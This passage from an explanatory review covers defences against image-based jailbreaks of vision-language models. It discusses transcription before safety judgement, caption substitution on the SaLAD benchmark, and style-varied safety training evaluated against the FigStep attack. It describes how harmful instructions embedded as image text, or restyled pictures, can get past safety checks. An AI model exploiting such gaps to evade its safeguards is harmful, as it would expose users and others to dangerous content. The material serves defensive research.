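where I is the image, T the transcription, S the safety judgement and R the response. In the second factor, the judgement depends on the transcription and no longer on the image.

Although the formula separates the three steps, in practice the same model performs them all in one answer with the image still in its input, so the look of the image could still affect the judgement. To enforce the separation, a developer would have to send only the transcription to another model or a fresh copy of the same one.

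Even so, the instruction cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from about 67% to 4%. Song and colleagues also tested three models on 300 harmless questions about documents and found no false refusals, so the true rate for similar questions is likely below about 1%. Borderline requests would be a harder test, because irrelevant image properties raised refusals most on those. The answers to the harmless questions also became more accurate, probably because transcribing the text first helps with ordinary reading too.

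The defence made outputs 102% longer on average, which roughly doubles the cost of generating them and adds a delay. It also depends on accurate transcription. In the range where the models were most vulnerable, they read between 78% and 98% of the characters correctly, while a separate text-recognition program read only 68%. Using such a program to transcribe would enforce the separation better but lose more of the words.

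Song and colleagues present the method as a minimal remedy for this kind of attack, not as a general moderation system. The method has nothing to transcribe when a picture shows a weapon without any writing on it.

### When a caption leaves out the danger

For pictures without text, the equivalent is a caption. A photograph and a watercolour of the same knife can have the same caption, but any caption leaves out most of the picture.

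Information theory puts a limit on what a caption can do. Let H be the hazard, X the picture and T a caption written from the picture alone. Then

I(H; T) ≤ I(H; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The caption can never reveal more about the hazard than the picture does, and whatever it omits, no later check of the caption can recover. Captioning can still improve safety if the model makes much better use of the words than of the picture. Whether it does depends on what the caption loses.

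*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaLAD, a benchmark where that loss matters. It has 2,013 everyday questions with real photographs. In the unsafe cases, the question and the user's intention seem harmless, and the hazard appears only in the picture. In one example, a user planning a 60-kilometre bicycle ride asks for advice about photographed gear that does not include a helmet. The model must give a specific warning, and a refusal without one counts as a failure.

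Lou and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions in 400 of the questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe cases in which each model gave a proper warning.

| Model | With the picture | Question only | Caption instead of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 32.0 | 24.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.0 | 23.5 | 27.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 28.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 |

Captions helped Llama slightly and hurt the other two models. The percentages imply about 200 unsafe cases, so Llama's gain of 4.5 points is nine questions and could be chance. InternVL did worse with captions than with no information about the picture.

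Lou and colleagues attribute the result to fine details that captions left out. The bicycle example makes this plausible, because captions usually list what is in a picture and seldom mention a missing helmet. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation, because models correctly answered over 80% of plain-text questions about the same risks in a separate multiple-choice test.

Two earlier studies found that models were safer with captions than with images. The results need not conflict. If a picture mainly shows a bomb, almost any caption will mention it, and the model can apply its training on text. But a caption may leave out the only evidence of danger when that danger is a small detail or a missing object. A caption written with the user's question in mind would probably keep more of the relevant details. A developer could also give the model both the picture and the caption, but then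 the picture's style reaches the model again.

Removing style can remove evidence that a model needs. A steady blue flame on a gas stove is normal, while a yellow one can be a sign that the stove is producing carbon monoxide. CLAP's training deletes such colour words. Similarly, the zebra lost its stripes under AdvBN, and the robot trained on shifted colours confused red and blue balls. A classifier that has learned to ignore the medium also cannot apply a policy that treats paintings differently from photographs.

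Captions are meant to prevent errors caused by style, but the model that writes them can also misidentify what a restyled picture shows. If the caption describes a weapon as a toy, the safety check will treat the weapon as a toy.

### Twelve styles of training picture

Developers might hope that varied styles in the safety-training data would make a model robust to restyled attacks. An experiment in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems relevant. The method trains a VLM on generated pictures of threatening scenes, such as dark rooms with warning signs and surveillance cameras. The pictures are paired with neutral questions, such as what the image shows, and the answers contain no refusals or safety labels. The hypothesis is that repeated exposure to such scenes makes the model more cautious.

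The full training set contains 700 pictures in a mixture of 12 styles. To see whether any one style was responsible for the effect, Yang and colleagues trained 12 versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on 50 pictures in a single style. They tested each version on FigStep, a jailbreak that puts harmful instructions into an image as written text. The attack succeeded 35.6% of the time on the original model and between 11.2% and 13.7% of the time on the 12 trained versions. The success rates for the versions trained on photorealistic and abstract pictures differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

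The style of the training pictures mattered very little, since the 12 results have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, small enough to be chance. The number of pictures and the language model used to write the training text mattered more. Training on all 700 pictures lowered the success rate to 6.8%. In another comparison, success rates ranged from 12.0% to 28.8% depending on which of four language models wrote the image descriptions and answers for a training set of 60 pictures.

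Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the pictures' content, not their style. The experiment supports only the claim about style, because all 12 sets showed threatening scenes and none was compared with 50 pictures of something else, such as gardens. Some of the benefit might come from training on short factual answers of any kind.

The experiment also does not show that the trained models resist restyled attacks. Yang and colleagues trained on 12 different styles but kept the attack's style the same, so they did not measure how the success rate changes when the attack is restyled. FigStep could succeed only 12% of the time after training on any of the 12 styles, and the same harmful content could still succeed much more often when it appears as a watercolour.

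To find out, researchers would have to restyle the attack images, check that the model can still read or recognise them, and test every trained version on every style. The training gives no particular reason to expect a good result, because it updated only the language model and left the vision encoder frozen. A restyled picture therefore produces the same embeddings as it did before training.
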